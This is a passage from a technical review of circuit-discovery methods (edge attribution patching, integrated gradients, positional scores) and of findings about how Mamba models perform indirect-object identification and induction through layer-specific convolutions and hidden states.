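- **SiLU** acts on the convolution's output and on the skip branch. It is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs and nearly a straight line for large positive ones. A gradient from the flat side misses a channel that is about to switch on.
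- **The step size** comes from softplus, which is also flat for strongly negative inputs. If a token barely writes to the state on one prompt, the gradient there hardly registers that it could.
- **The decay** is an exponential of the step size. In the table's example, a token that left the old state almost intact now erases nearly all of it. The gradient at the clean end overestimates this change five times, and the gradient at the corrupted end underestimates it 27 times.
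- **Products** occur in three places. The write multiplies Δ_t, W_B x_t and x_t, the readout multiplies C_t by the state, and the skip branch multiplies the SSM's output.
- **Normalisation** divides the layer's input by its overall size, which isn't a linear operation either.

An edge between whole layers passes through all of these at once.

Syed and colleagues measured the resulting error in the small transformer that completes Python documentation. Attribution scores explained 27% of the variation in the true patching effects, and the fitted line suggested that they overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. The worst outliers were all edges from the embedding. Mamba's graph has 49 such edges, and a name swap changes the embedding directly.

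EAP still recovered manually identified circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. This is plausible because a search only needs the important edges to rank near the top. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that these manually identified circuits are imperfect references.

### Average the gradient between the two runs

Integrated gradients replaces the single gradient with the average of gradients taken at points between the clean and corrupted activations. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso run the model n times, patching every edge by a fraction α that takes the values 0, 1/(n−1), 2/(n−1) and so on up to 1. They find that 5 to 10 values are usually enough. Each run gives a score for every edge, and an edge's final score is its mean across runs.

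Their printed formula for the partial patch has a sign error:

input_j − α (output_i + corrupted output_i)

With α = 1, this should equal their formula for an ordinary patch, which subtracts the output and adds the corrupted one. As printed, it subtracts both. In the earlier example, layer 2's input was 0, layer 1 added −3, and its corrupted output was 4, so the full patch gave 7. The printed formula gives 0 − (−3 + 4) = −1. The version that agrees with the ordinary patch is

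patched input_j = input_j − α (output_i − corrupted output_i)

which gives 3.5 at α = 0.5 and 7 at α = 1. The printed version is probably a typing error, but anyone who copies it into code will get gradients from activations that belong to neither run nor to any point between them.

The mean in the last column of the table could also be more accurate if the two ends of the path had half weight, since each represents half as much of the path as a point between them. The same five gradients then give −1.03 for the sigmoid and −1.01 for the decay, instead of −0.83 and −1.25. The other two rows stay the same.

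The partial patches also shift different layers by different amounts, because the formula uses each layer's output from the current run, which already reflects the partial patches before it. If the layers were linear, a path through three edges at α = 0.5 would keep only 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8 of the clean signal. Most of the gradients for long paths are therefore taken near the corrupted end.

### Keep the tokens apart

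Step 5 adds up each edge's score over all tokens. If an edge scores +0.5 at one token and −0.5 at another, its total is 0, and the search discards it even though patching it at either token would change the answer. Taking the absolute value of the total doesn't help, because the scores have already canceled.

For positional EAP, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso omit only the sum over tokens, so every edge gets a separate score at every position. They still sum over the 1,024 dimensions of the residual stream and average over prompts. Computing all 24,500 scores takes the same model runs as computing the original 1,225.

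Haklay and colleagues measured how cancellation affects edge rankings for IOI in GPT-2 Small. They ranked the edges by summing absolute scores over tokens, which prevents cancellation, and again by summing signed scores. The top 1% of edges differed by 17.1% between the two methods, compared with 3.9% when they used the same method on different subsets of the prompts.

Summing can also rank the wrong edges too high. An edge that scores 0.04 at each of 20 tokens totals 0.8 and outranks one that scores 0.5 at the single token where it matters. When Haklay and colleagues compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest single score, the top 1% of edges differed by 17.5%, again against a control of under 4%.

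Averaging over prompts is still a problem for the positional scores in Mamba, because Ensign and Garriga-Alonso draw at random from five kinds of corruption. If the kinds are equally common, the average is biased towards edges at later tokens. At the position of name 1, the clean and corrupted runs differ only if the corruption changed name 1, which only one of the five kinds does. The other four contribute a score of exactly zero there, but all five can contribute at the position of name 5. Ranking edges separately for each kind of corruption would avoid this bias.

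### Find the smallest sufficient set

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso rank the edges by score, then use binary search to look for the fewest edges that keep accuracy at 85%. On the whole-layer graph, the first test keeps the 612 top-ranked edges. The next keeps 306 if the first passes and about 918 if it fails. The search needs 11 tests for this graph and 15 for the positional one.

With ten values of α, the procedure takes about two dozen forward runs and ten backward passes over the prompts, compared with 1,225 forward runs for ACDC on the same graph.

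The search can miss a smaller circuit. Suppose accuracy is 88% with 612 edges, 83% with 306 and 86% with 150. The search accepts 612, rejects 306, and then tries only sizes between the two, so it never tests 150.

Whether edges are ranked by absolute or signed score also affects what the circuit means. Syed and colleagues rank by absolute score, which keeps strongly harmful edges along with helpful ones. Ranking by signed score would put the harmful edges last and patch them first, so a search for 85% accuracy could reach its target sooner by leaving out components that oppose the right name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso write only that they sort by attribution, without specifying which score they use.

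### Edges between tokens

Positional EAP for Mamba has no edges between tokens, because its formula multiplies a change in the residual stream by a gradient at the same token. The gradient includes the effect of information that a layer moves to later tokens. If layer 39 stores a name and reads it out at the last token, the gradient at layer 39's input reflects the whole effect, but you can't tell from the score which later token received the information.

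Haklay and colleagues add the missing edges for transformers. Their position-aware EAP connects an attention head at one token to the same head at each earlier token with three edges, for the query, key and value. To score the value edge from token s to token t, they replace only the value vector at s, recompute the head's output at t exactly, and multiply the change by the gradient at that output. The method therefore uses the linear approximation only for the computation after the head.

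An equivalent for Mamba is possible in principle. The SSM's output at token t is a sum with one term M_(t,s) x_s per earlier token, so a program could replace one term and multiply the change by the gradient at the SSM's output. That would be like a value edge. Query and key edges have no clean counterpart, because x_s also sets the step size at token s, which affects how much everything older decays. The convolution complicates this further by copying token s into later SSM inputs. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso do not attempt such edges.

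Haklay and colleagues used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to check them. On the task of continuing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", position-aware circuits in GPT-2 Small needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits to match the full model about as well. Position-aware circuits were also much smaller for IOI in GPT-2 Small and Llama-3-8B, and for gender bias in Llama-3-8B. An ordinary circuit has to include an edge at every token or at none, so some of this reduction comes from being able to leave tokens out.

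Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the schema that divides prompts of unequal length into spans. The automatic schemas worked about as well as human ones when Claude was also shown which tokens strongly influenced the studied model's answer. Without this information, Claude put all four digits of the starting year into one span. The human schema separated the century from the last two digits, which the studied model has to compare, and the small circuits found with it were more faithful.

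The same care would matter in Mamba, because layer 39 takes in each name one token late. A schema that puts "Martha" and the following "and" into one span would hide that delay.

### How reliable the scores are now

Much of the recent evidence comes from the 2025 Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares circuit-finding methods on shared tasks and scores submitted circuits on a hidden test set. Two of its tasks, IOI and arithmetic, are well studied, and it includes two sets of multiple-choice questions because nobody had studied them this way. The best single method overall was a form of EAP with integrated gradients that Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov proposed in 2024. It blends only the clean and corrupted input embeddings, and the model computes everything after them. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso instead blend the contributions on every edge, so the benchmark result doesn't directly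 cover their version.

In the benchmark's shared task, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*) tried to beat that method by combining several. Their measure of circuit performance compares the circuit's task score with the full model's over a range of circuit sizes, and values above 1 mean that the circuits did better at the task than the full model. Averaging three forms of EAP left the mean at 1.59, the same as the baseline. Adding edge pruning, which trains a mask over the edges, raised it to 1.83. The gap between the circuit's behaviour and the model's, measured separately, stayed at 0.03. Since the circuits were already outperforming the model, the gain in performance doesn't make them more accurate descriptions of it.

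Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, looked at the error in individual scores. They add the next term of the Taylor expansion:

effect ≈ gradient · δ + ½ δᵀ H δ

Here δ is the change in the activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. One more backward pass gives the new term without computing H in full. When the change is large, the method splits it into several steps and applies the formula to each.

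When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −6, one such step estimates the change in output as −0.21, while the true change is −0.995. Five steps give −0.99, mostly because the steps are shorter. Real models behave similarly. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One second-order step | Five second-order steps | Integrated gradients, ten points |
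|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow to run |

With enough steps, the two refinements are about equally accurate on the smaller models, but neither fixes the poor results on the factual task. The version of integrated gradients in this comparison patches one component at a time, which takes more compute than patching all edges together as EAP does.

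Zhang and Wang also traced the source of the error. The curvature of the whole network after the patched component was 2 to 66 times that of the component, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting for the component's own curvature made the scores worse. If the same is true of Mamba, the error in an edge into layer 15 comes largely from the layers after it, including the SSM in layer 39, so a fix inside layer 15 would not be enough.

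The reliability score divides the size of the second-order term by the size of the gradient estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose estimate was off by more than half. Only 36% of the flagged components were that far off. The score is useful for deciding which edges to actually patch.

The tests by Haklay and colleagues, in the benchmark, and by Zhang and Wang all used transformers, not recurrent models. The nearest evidence for Mamba comes from Qwen and Gemma, where the second-order correction helped. Their feed-forward blocks multiply two branches, much as Mamba does with its skip branch. But no transformer has a counterpart to Mamba's decay, which compounds over a dozen tokens.

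For Mamba-370M, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso plot the attribution scores and the actual effects from their ACDC run but don't calculate how well the two agree. The whole-layer graph is small enough to measure this directly, because 1,225 runs would give the true effect of every edge to compare with its estimate.

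## The indirect-object circuit found in Mamba-370M

Indirect object identification (IOI) is a good task for a first study of Mamba because researchers already know in some detail how a transformer solves it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced the circuit in GPT-2 Small by hand, working back from the output with path patching. This method replaces an activation but lets the change spread only along chosen paths.

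### How GPT-2 Small solves the task

The GPT-2 circuit consists of 26 attention heads. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it works as follows:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write a signal that this name has come up before. Induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, add a signal of the same kind.
2. At the last token, four heads attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to later heads. The signal mostly concerns where the first "John" stood and, to a lesser degree, which name it was.
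3. Three name-mover heads, also at the last token, copy whichever name they attend to. The signal steers them away from "John", so "Mary" gets 59% of their attention on average.

The GPT-2 Small circuit also includes eight backup heads. When Wang, Variengien and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over the copying. Two other heads lower the correct name's logit. When they replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the model kept 87% of its logit difference of 3.56. This test left all the MLPs in place, and GPT-2 Small can't do the task without them.

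Mamba has no heads to sort into such groups, so Ensign and Garriga-Alonso began with whole layers.

### Layers 0 and 39

The first experiment replaced one layer's input at one token with its value from the corrupted prompt. The patch changed only that layer's input, so it affected later layers only through that layer's output. The experiment covered every token at all 48 layers, separately for each of the five corruptions, and each plot averages 80 prompt pairs. Patching layer 0 or 39 moved the answer furthest towards the corrupted one.

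A second experiment set one layer's contribution to zero at every token and measured the probability of the right name among four candidates, the names in the clean and corrupted prompts. The full model gives the right name a probability of 83%. Layers 0 and 39 again stood out as necessary.

Most other layers were less critical, and the model still worked with about half of them removed. The remaining layers can evidently use a residual stream that lacks many of its usual contributions, perhaps because all layers write and read names in the same directions. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso point out that the result also fits other explanations. The model might use different directions from the embedding to layer 0, from layer 0 to layer 39 and from layer 39 to the output, or its layers might be able to read several kinds of direction at once.

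It is unclear whether layer 39 is special for names or matters for most text. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* places a bottleneck at layer 20 of the 24-layer Mamba-130M on Wikipedia text, about the same relative depth as layer 39 in Mamba-370M. This is only a hint that layer 39 matters for most text, because that paper uses "bottleneck" for a layer where a measure of how the model uses its parameters jumps and where amplifying selected activations improves benchmark results, while for IOI it means a layer the task can't do without.

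### The layers that must move information between tokens

The greedy search for layers that must move information between tokens left layer 0 out of 82% of its sets, so layer 0 seems to process each name mostly at that name's own position. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set. Layer 39 was always restored first, and restoring it had a large effect.

Researchers suspect that the earliest layers of transformers combine the tokens of a multi-token word into one representation. Layer 0 of Mamba might do this too, but the IOI task would not require it because the prompts use only single-token names.

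Layer 15 is harder to explain. A greedy search builds on its own earlier choices, so it can include a layer that a better combination would not need. Layer 15 appeared for every pairing of template and corruption, which makes it less likely that the search included it by accident, though the templates are very similar. It also stands out in the results of edge attribution patching. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not investigate what information the layer moves.

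### Layer 39 stores each name one token late

To see what information layer 39 retains, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between what each token writes to the hidden state, B_s x_s, and the hidden state h_t at the other tokens. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If a token's write is still similar to the hidden state many tokens later, the state has retained information from that token.

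The tokens just after the names left lasting traces, rather than the names themselves. In the prompt about Sally, Martha and Edwin, "Martha" is at position 5, and the trace would come from "and" at position 6. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso treated this pattern only as a lead, because it varied with the names in the prompt and because similarity doesn't show that the model uses what is stored.

Layer 39's own convolution causes the delay by moving the name from position 5 to position 6. Corrupting one slice of the convolution at a time produced the large effect at slice −1, on the token after the changed name. That slice reads position 5 while the layer processes position 6. If an earlier layer had already copied "Martha" to position 6, layer 39 would have read it there through slice 0, and the large effect would have come from that slice.

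The ACDC run inside the layers gave the same result. Wang, Ge and colleagues found that names also enter the state one token late in the smaller Mamba-130M.

Patching layer 39's hidden state confirms the timing. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that patching had an effect only from the token after the changed name through the last token. Layer 39 therefore holds "Martha" in its state for the last 14 tokens of the sample prompt.

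The shift also occurs for entities other than people, since their similarity plots show the same lines. For names of several tokens, the line appears after the first token, so other layers may have to handle the remaining tokens. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso don't know why Mamba shifts names.

### Swapping names by adding vectors

If layer 39 takes in a name as a vector, changing the vector should change the name. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso ran the model on a large set of IOI prompts and stored layer 39's SSM input at the token after each name. They averaged these inputs for each combination of name and position in the prompt, such as "John" as name 2, with 50 to 100 values in each average.

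They tried two ways of writing a new name. One replaces the SSM input after the old name with the average for the new name. The other keeps the actual input and changes only the difference between the two names:

new x_(t+1) = x_(t+1) − average for the old name + average for the new name

Here t is the position of the name. To turn "Martha" into "Lucas" in the sample prompt, the change goes into x_6.

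Replacement worked adequately, but subtracting and adding worked better, making the new name's logit exceed the old one's more than 95% of the time. It probably works better because it leaves everything else in x_6 unchanged, including information about the word "and" and the rest of the sentence, which the average blurs.

The success of these swaps also supports the one-token delay. If the SSM had also read the name at the name's own position, the old name would still have reached the state.

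Ensign and Garriga-Alonso conclude that layer 39's SSM represents names linearly, meaning that a name corresponds to a direction that can be added or removed. They expected this because the recurrence only shrinks the hidden state h and adds to it. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes the finding as key operations performed linearly in layer 39's hidden state, which goes further than the experiment. The swaps changed the SSM input x_t, which also sets the layer's coefficients, so adding a fixed vector to x_t doesn't add a fixed vector to h_t. The swaps do show that the layer responds to name vectors in its input much as if they added up.

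They also plotted how the step size Δ_t adds or removes information at different tokens, but learned little from it.

### First and second mentions

Because each position in the prompt had its own averages, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso could also take the vector for "John" as name 1 and write it at the position of name 3. A vector from any of the first three name positions worked in the other two, which suggests that layer 39 does not need information about the order of the names. The model might instead have other circuits that correct a wrong position, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

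Names 4 and 5 were much less compatible with the first three. They are second mentions, so the test works differently for them. In the sample prompt, Edwin and Sally occur twice and the answer is Martha. Writing "Martha" over the final "Sally" makes Sally the only name that occurs once, and the swap succeeds if Sally's logit then exceeds Martha's.

Something must therefore mark second mentions before the names enter layer 39's state. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso considered whether the layer's convolution could do this by picking up the full stop between the clauses. Because slice −3 is always zero, the convolution reaches back only two tokens, so the full stop is out of range at the token after name 5. They concluded that an earlier layer must have moved information between tokens.

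The paper's argument is weaker than it looks, because the convolution has other clues. After name 3 it covers "and", "Edwin" and "went", and after name 5 it covers "and", "Sally" and "gave", so the verbs could distinguish the two places. After name 4 it does reach the full stop. Patching the slices can't rule out that the convolution uses these clues, because the verbs and the full stop are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts. The greedy search supports the paper's conclusion better, since it always needed layer 15 as well as layer 39.

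These results would fit a simple algorithm in which layer 39 adds first mentions of names to its state with one sign and second mentions with the opposite sign, so that the repeated names cancel and the answer remains. The layer would need to track which clause a name is in, but not whether the name is repeated. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test this idea. A first check would be whether a name's average vector in the second clause points roughly opposite to its average vector in the first.

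### Where layer 39 writes the answer

Layer 39 could pass its result to later layers at any token. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso replaced its contribution with the corrupted value, one token at a time, and only the replacement at the last token mattered.

Positional edge attribution patching seemed to give a conflicting result. The graph that reached the 85% accuracy target keeps 18 outgoing edges from layer 39. Only five are at the last token, and these lead to layers 43, 45, 46 and 47 and to the output. The other 13 are at earlier tokens, including seven at "gave", where layer 39 takes in name 5.

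The attribution scores of these 13 edges were very low. When Ensign and Garriga-Alonso removed them all, accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.8% and the mean normalised logit difference from 0.877 to 0.873. They suggest that the edges are mostly spurious, or that some backup behaviour compensates for their removal. Either way, nearly all of layer 39's contribution to the task passes through the last token.

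### The positional graph

In the rest of the graph, most edges run from the embedding and layer 0 to the other early layers, and from those layers to layer 39. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list more than 500 edges, at least 2% of the 24,500 possible. Most layers up to layer 40 receive all five names directly from the embedding, layer 0 or both, while layers 41 to 47 receive none of them directly from either.

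Layer 39 has 39 layers before it, so there are 195 possible edges into it at the five name tokens. The graph keeps 184 of them, even though the model works with half its layers missing. Both can be true because corrupting an edge supplies a wrong name, which can do more harm than a missing one.

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso therefore picture the early layers as enriching each name in place until layer 39 collects it. To find layers with another role, they looked for those that lack a direct edge for some name. Four of these, layers 1, 3, 5 and 9, connect only to the embedding, layer 0 and layer 39. The others are more entangled:

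| Layer | Names missing from the embedding and layer 0 | What other layers supply at those names | Where the layer sends its contribution at those names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 1 | nothing | name 1 to layer 39 |
| 31 | 2, 3, 5 | name 5 from layer 29 | names 2 and 3 to layer 39, name 5 to layer 34 |
| 32 | 1, 4 | name 4 from layers 28 and 30 | name 1 to layer 39, name 4 to layer 34 |
| 33 | 1, 2, 3 | nothing | names 2 and 3 to layer 39, name 1 to layer 35 |
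| 34 | 1, 4, 5 | name 4 from layer 32, name 5 from layers 28 and 31 | name 1 to layer 39 |
| 40 | 4, 5 | nothing | nowhere |

Some of these edges can't have any effect. For example, the graph keeps the edge from layer 28 to layer 39 at name 1, although layer 28 receives no clean input there. The clean and corrupted prompts are identical before name 1, so layer 28 makes the same contribution at that token as in the corrupted run, and keeping the edge is the same as deleting it. This also applies to the edges from layers 1, 5, 32 and 34 to layer 39 at name 1. Edge attribution patching can keep such edges because it ranks every edge separately.

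The edges at names 4 and 5 look more meaningful. Layers 28 and 30 feed layer 32 at name 4, and layer 32 feeds layer 34. At name 5, layer 29 feeds layer 31, and layers 28 and 31 feed layer 34. Layer 34 has no outgoing edges at either name, but it has an edge to layer 39 at the "and" after name 4, as do layers 31 and 32. Each positional edge stays at one token, so if the information about name 4 takes this route, layer 34 must move it forward by one token, much as layer 39 does. These chains exist only for the repeated names, which makes this group of layers a good candidate for marking second mentions, but no patching experiment has tested this inference from the graph.

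Layers 28, 29, 30, 33, 35, 37 and 38 also have edges to layer 39 at the last token. That token is "to" in both prompts, so these layers' contributions can differ there only if some layer has already carried information about the names to that position. Layer 39 uses its input at the last token to compute its readout coefficients and its skip branch, so information arriving there could affect which stored name it retrieves. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso did not test this either.

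Layer 35 has so many connections that the graph is drawn both with and without it. The automatic search does not show what any edge carries. Separate patching and swapping experiments revealed the function of layer 39.

### Before and after layer 39

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso list two large gaps. One is the movement of information between tokens before layer 39, which includes layer 15, the chains through layers 28 to 34 and whatever marks a second mention. In GPT-2 Small, heads that detect and suppress repeated names do the corresponding work. Researchers could see which tokens those heads attend to by inspecting their attention patterns, which Mamba doesn't have.

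Ensign and Garriga-Alonso also did not explain how the model turns layer 39's output into a prediction. Part of that output goes straight to the end of the residual stream, and part goes through layers 43, 45, 46 and 47. These layers could be strengthening the correct name, weakening the others or converting layer 39's output into a form that the final projection can use. Layer 40 is also unexplained. It receives edges from layer 39 at six earlier tokens but none at the last token.

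They propose training sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a small number of active features, and then running edge attribution patching between features instead of layers. The MambaCoders in Ruggeri's *Mambacoders find interpretable Mamba feature circuits* are a related tool, but they treat the convolution as scaling, which would hide the step in which layer 39 moves a name to the next token.

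## Induction in Mamba and the short convolution that replaces previous-token heads

Layer 39 of Mamba-370M takes in each name one token late because its own convolution moves the name forward. The same delay occurs in induction, which is easier to study because the prompts can be random tokens and the answer depends on only two of them. Transformers perform induction with a previous-token head and an induction head, while Mamba-130M does most of it in layer 17 of 24.

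### Tracing the answer back through layer 17

Wang and colleagues built random sequences of the form [A][B] … [A], after which the model should predict B. They corrupted each sequence by replacing B with another token, B′, and used path patching to find which activations carry the difference to the output. A patch could affect the output through any path that avoided the hidden states of other layers. The two copies of A were 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 tokens apart, and each condition used 128 sequences.

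The search began with the hidden state just before the second A. At these distances, the convolution can't reach back to the first pair, so anything a layer itself carries forward about B must be in that state. Patching the state of layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2. A drop of 8.1 divides B's odds against any token with an unchanged logit by about 3,300. Layer 20 had the next largest effect, with drops of 0.7 to 2.0.

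Layer 17's state is a sum of contributions from each token, so Wang and colleagues patched the layer's SSM input, x_t, one token at a time. Only the patch at the token after B mattered. The SSM input there mixes the convolution inputs of the last few tokens. They patched those one by one too, first with B changed and then with the first A changed instead ([A′][B] … [A]). The table shows how far each patch lowered the logit of B.

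| Distance between the two As | Layer 17, hidden state | Layer 20, hidden state | Layer 17, SSM input after B | Layer 17, convolution input at B (B changed) | Layer 17, convolution input at A (A changed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9.65 | 2.02 | 9.69 | 9.11 | 8.27 |
| 16 | 8.09 | 1.81 | 11.25 | 15.17 | 9.44 |
| 32 | 8.73 | 1.48 | 16.84 | 13.95 | 11.35 |
| 64 | 10.16 | 0.99 | 10.64 | 13.71 | 9.07 |
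| 128 | 8.44 | 0.66 | 9.13 | 9.50 | 8.96 |

The convolution also puts B into the SSM inputs at B itself and two tokens later, but those copies have little effect. Patching the input at B changed the logit by at most 0.01, and patching the input two tokens later changed it by at most 0.52.

The second corruption shows that layer 17 gets nearly all of its information about A through its own convolution. If an earlier layer had already copied A to B's position, as a previous-token head does, changing A would also change layer 17's convolution input at B, and patching that input would have a large effect on the logit. Patching it moved the logit by only −1.5 to +0.7, while patching the convolution input at A lowered it by 8 to 11.

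The patching results are noisier than the overall finding suggests. Patching one SSM input lowered the logit more than patching the whole state at every distance, and almost twice as much at distance 32, even though that input can affect the answer only through the state. Differences between the random samples could explain part of this, as could interactions between the patched write and the rest of the state. Wang and colleagues report only averages, so the spread is unknown. They also treat the layers other than 17 and 20 as mostly irrelevant, yet patching the state of layer 12 lowered the logit by 2.18 at distance 64 and 1.94 at distance 128, more than patching layer 20 did. At shorter distances, the effect of layer 12 was smaller and changed sign, so the layer may matter only when the pair is far back.

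### Why A and B have to enter the state together

The SSM equations explain why one layer needs both tokens in the same input. At token s, the layer computes the write from x_s alone: the write is Δ_s (W_B x_s) x_s, where W_B x_s is a list of 16 numbers that all channels share. At a later token t, it reads the state with another list of 16 numbers, W_C x_t. If we ignore the decay in between, token s contributes to one channel's output

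Δ_s × (W_C x_t · W_B x_s) × x_s

This has the form of attention, with W_C x_t as the query, W_B x_s as the key and x_s as the value. *Mamba-3* uses the same correspondence.

For induction, the key must identify A and the value must identify B, and both come from the same vector x_s. Without a convolution or help from an earlier layer, the SSM input at "Potter" contains only "Potter", so the layer would store "Potter" under the key "Potter" and have nothing useful to retrieve at a second "Harry". With the convolution, the SSM input at the word after "Harry Potter" contains "Harry" through slice −2 and "Potter" through slice −1, so the layer can store "Potter" under the key "Harry".

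The query at the second "Harry" reads that name through slice 0, while the key read it through slice −2. This need not cause a mismatch, because W_B and W_C are separate matrices. W_B can draw on channels where slice −2 dominates, and W_C on channels where slice 0 does. Wang and colleagues didn't patch anything at the second A, so they have stronger evidence for how layer 17 stores the pair than for how it retrieves it.

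They conclude that the two architectures implement the same algorithm:

| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Combine A with B | a previous-token head copies A into the residual stream at B | layer 17's convolution puts A and B into its SSM input one token after B |
| Keep the pair | the residual stream at B, which later layers can read | layer 17's own hidden state |
| Find the pair at the second A | an induction head compares its query with the key at every earlier token | layer 17 reads its state with coefficients it computes from the second A |
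| Produce B | the induction head copies B to the current position | layer 17's contribution raises the logit of B |

The main difference is that a transformer needs two attention layers in sequence, while one Mamba layer can do all four steps.

### What an automated search would need

Wang and colleagues found this circuit by hand, choosing each patch after seeing the result of the last, and they name automated discovery as a next step. Running ACDC on the same prompts would need some care, because when only B changes, the clean and corrupted runs are identical at the first A. Patching the edge for slice −2 at the token after B would then replace a vector with itself, so ACDC would delete the edge even though it carries A.

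The other corruption, which changes A, makes that edge visible but leaves the prompt without a new right answer, so the normalised logit difference can't be computed. A text with two pairs, [A][B] … [C][D] … [A], avoids both problems. The right answer is B, and swapping either B with D or the first A with C changes it to D. The first swap tests the route of the values, and the second tests the route of the keys. A search over both corruptions could keep both slices.

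A positional graph with whole layers as nodes would recover the circuit, with edges into layer 17 at A and at B and an edge from layer 17 to the output at the second A. It would not show that the write happens one token late, because the convolution combines A and B inside the layer 17 node. Showing the delay requires slice edges or separate patches on the SSM input.

### Small models trained to recall pairs

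Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained small models from scratch on a task that isolates induction. Each document lists key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then repeats one key, and the model has to supply its value. The documents had 32 pairs drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192 symbols. The best two-layer Mamba gave the right answer an average probability of 90.3%, compared with 100% for attention.

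Changing the relevant key in the document cut the probability of the correct answer to about 5% in both models. Restoring the clean activation at a single token, between layer 0 and layer 1, then showed how each model retrieved the answer. In the attention model, restoring the value's position brought the probability back to 100%, because layer 0 had copied the key there, as a previous-token head would. In Mamba, restoring the value's position left the probability at 5.4%, but restoring the final token brought back the full 90.3%, because layer 0 had already retrieved the answer by itself.

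One layer should therefore be enough for Mamba. A one-layer Mamba got 96.25% of the answers right, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version, while a one-layer attention model failed.

Arora and colleagues then retrained Mamba with shorter convolutions. It failed to learn the task with no convolution or with a filter one token long, but performance jumped once the filter covered two tokens. Because these models trained without the longer filter from the start, the experiment shows what Mamba can learn, not what a trained model would lose if its convolution were removed.

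Restoring the convolution's output at one token showed where the convolution moves the key. Ten of the trained models learned the task to a useful degree. In nine of them, layer 0's convolution moved the key to the position of the next key, which is "C" for the pair "A 2" in the example. The tenth moved the key to the position of its own value, in layer 1. Arora and colleagues call the layout in the nine models unusual but still count it as induction, since the layer first associates the key with the value and then retrieves the pair.

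The experiment changes only the keys, so it directly tracks only the key. But the equations imply that the value must be in the same SSM input.

### How long the convolution has to be

The usual layout needs a kernel that spans three tokens. In "A 2 C", the filter at "C" has to read "C" with slice 0, "2" with slice −1 and "A" with slice −2. The first version of Mamba has four slices, but slice −3 is always zero in Mamba-370M, which leaves the three that this layout needs.

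Mamba learned the task even with a kernel of two tokens, which can't reach from the next key back to the original one, so those models must store the pair some other way. A relay, in which layer 0 moves the key one step and layer 1 does the rest, doesn't fit the evidence, because restoring the activation between the layers at the value's position helped none of the models with shorter kernels. The remaining option is to store the pair at the value itself, where slice 0 reads "2" and slice −1 reads "A". This is an inference, since Arora and colleagues don't report patches inside the length-two models. If it is right, Mamba can do without the one-token delay and adopts it only when the kernel is long enough.

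Results from other architectures support the idea that a short convolution can stand in for a previous-token head. Based, a model that alternates short convolutions with a simplified form of attention, reached 98.9% on the recall task, and its convolution moved the key to the value without delay. Arora and colleagues also cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that a one-layer attention model can learn induction if it has a convolution of length two. But a short convolution isn't sufficient, since Hyena, another recurrent-style model that has one, reached only 29.9% on the recall task.

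### Induction without the convolution

In the recall task, a key and its value are always neighbours. Arora and colleagues also built Associative Treecall, a task in which the key and value aren't always adjacent. A random grammar generates a string whose symbols form a tree, and the model is given one symbol and must return its parent. The parent can be at any of several positions to the right of the symbol, so a fixed filter can't reliably pair the two.

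Mamba did at least as well as every other design on this task, and it still learned the task without a convolution. At width 256, Mamba without the convolution scored 93.4%, slightly above Based with its convolutions (92.2%). Restoring the activation at the value's position between the layers now recovered most of the answer, as in the attention model. Without the convolution, Mamba had learned a different mechanism, two-layer induction, with the layer 0 SSM acting as a previous-token head.

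It's unclear why the same model can't do this for the recall task, which looks easier because the distance never varies. The tree task had only 20 symbols, however, and some answers can be guessed from the grammar alone, so models scored well above zero even with the key corrupted. The two tasks differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters.

### Gathering and aggregating in larger models

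Text rarely consists of paired tokens, and larger recurrent models also have to collect information over whole phrases. Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, studied this with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam answered by letter. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, with Falcon-Mamba-7B, which uses the first version of Mamba, and Llamba-8B, which uses Mamba-2. They treated each SSM channel in Falcon-Mamba as a small attention head.

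All three models used gather heads and aggregate heads. A gather head condenses a segment, such as one answer option, into the segment's last token, usually the line break. An aggregate head in a later layer picks out the most relevant of these summaries. A gather head is similar to a previous-token head, but it covers a whole segment instead of one step. An option such as "B. Access Point" followed by a line break is longer than the convolution's reach, so the SSM has to do most of the gathering.

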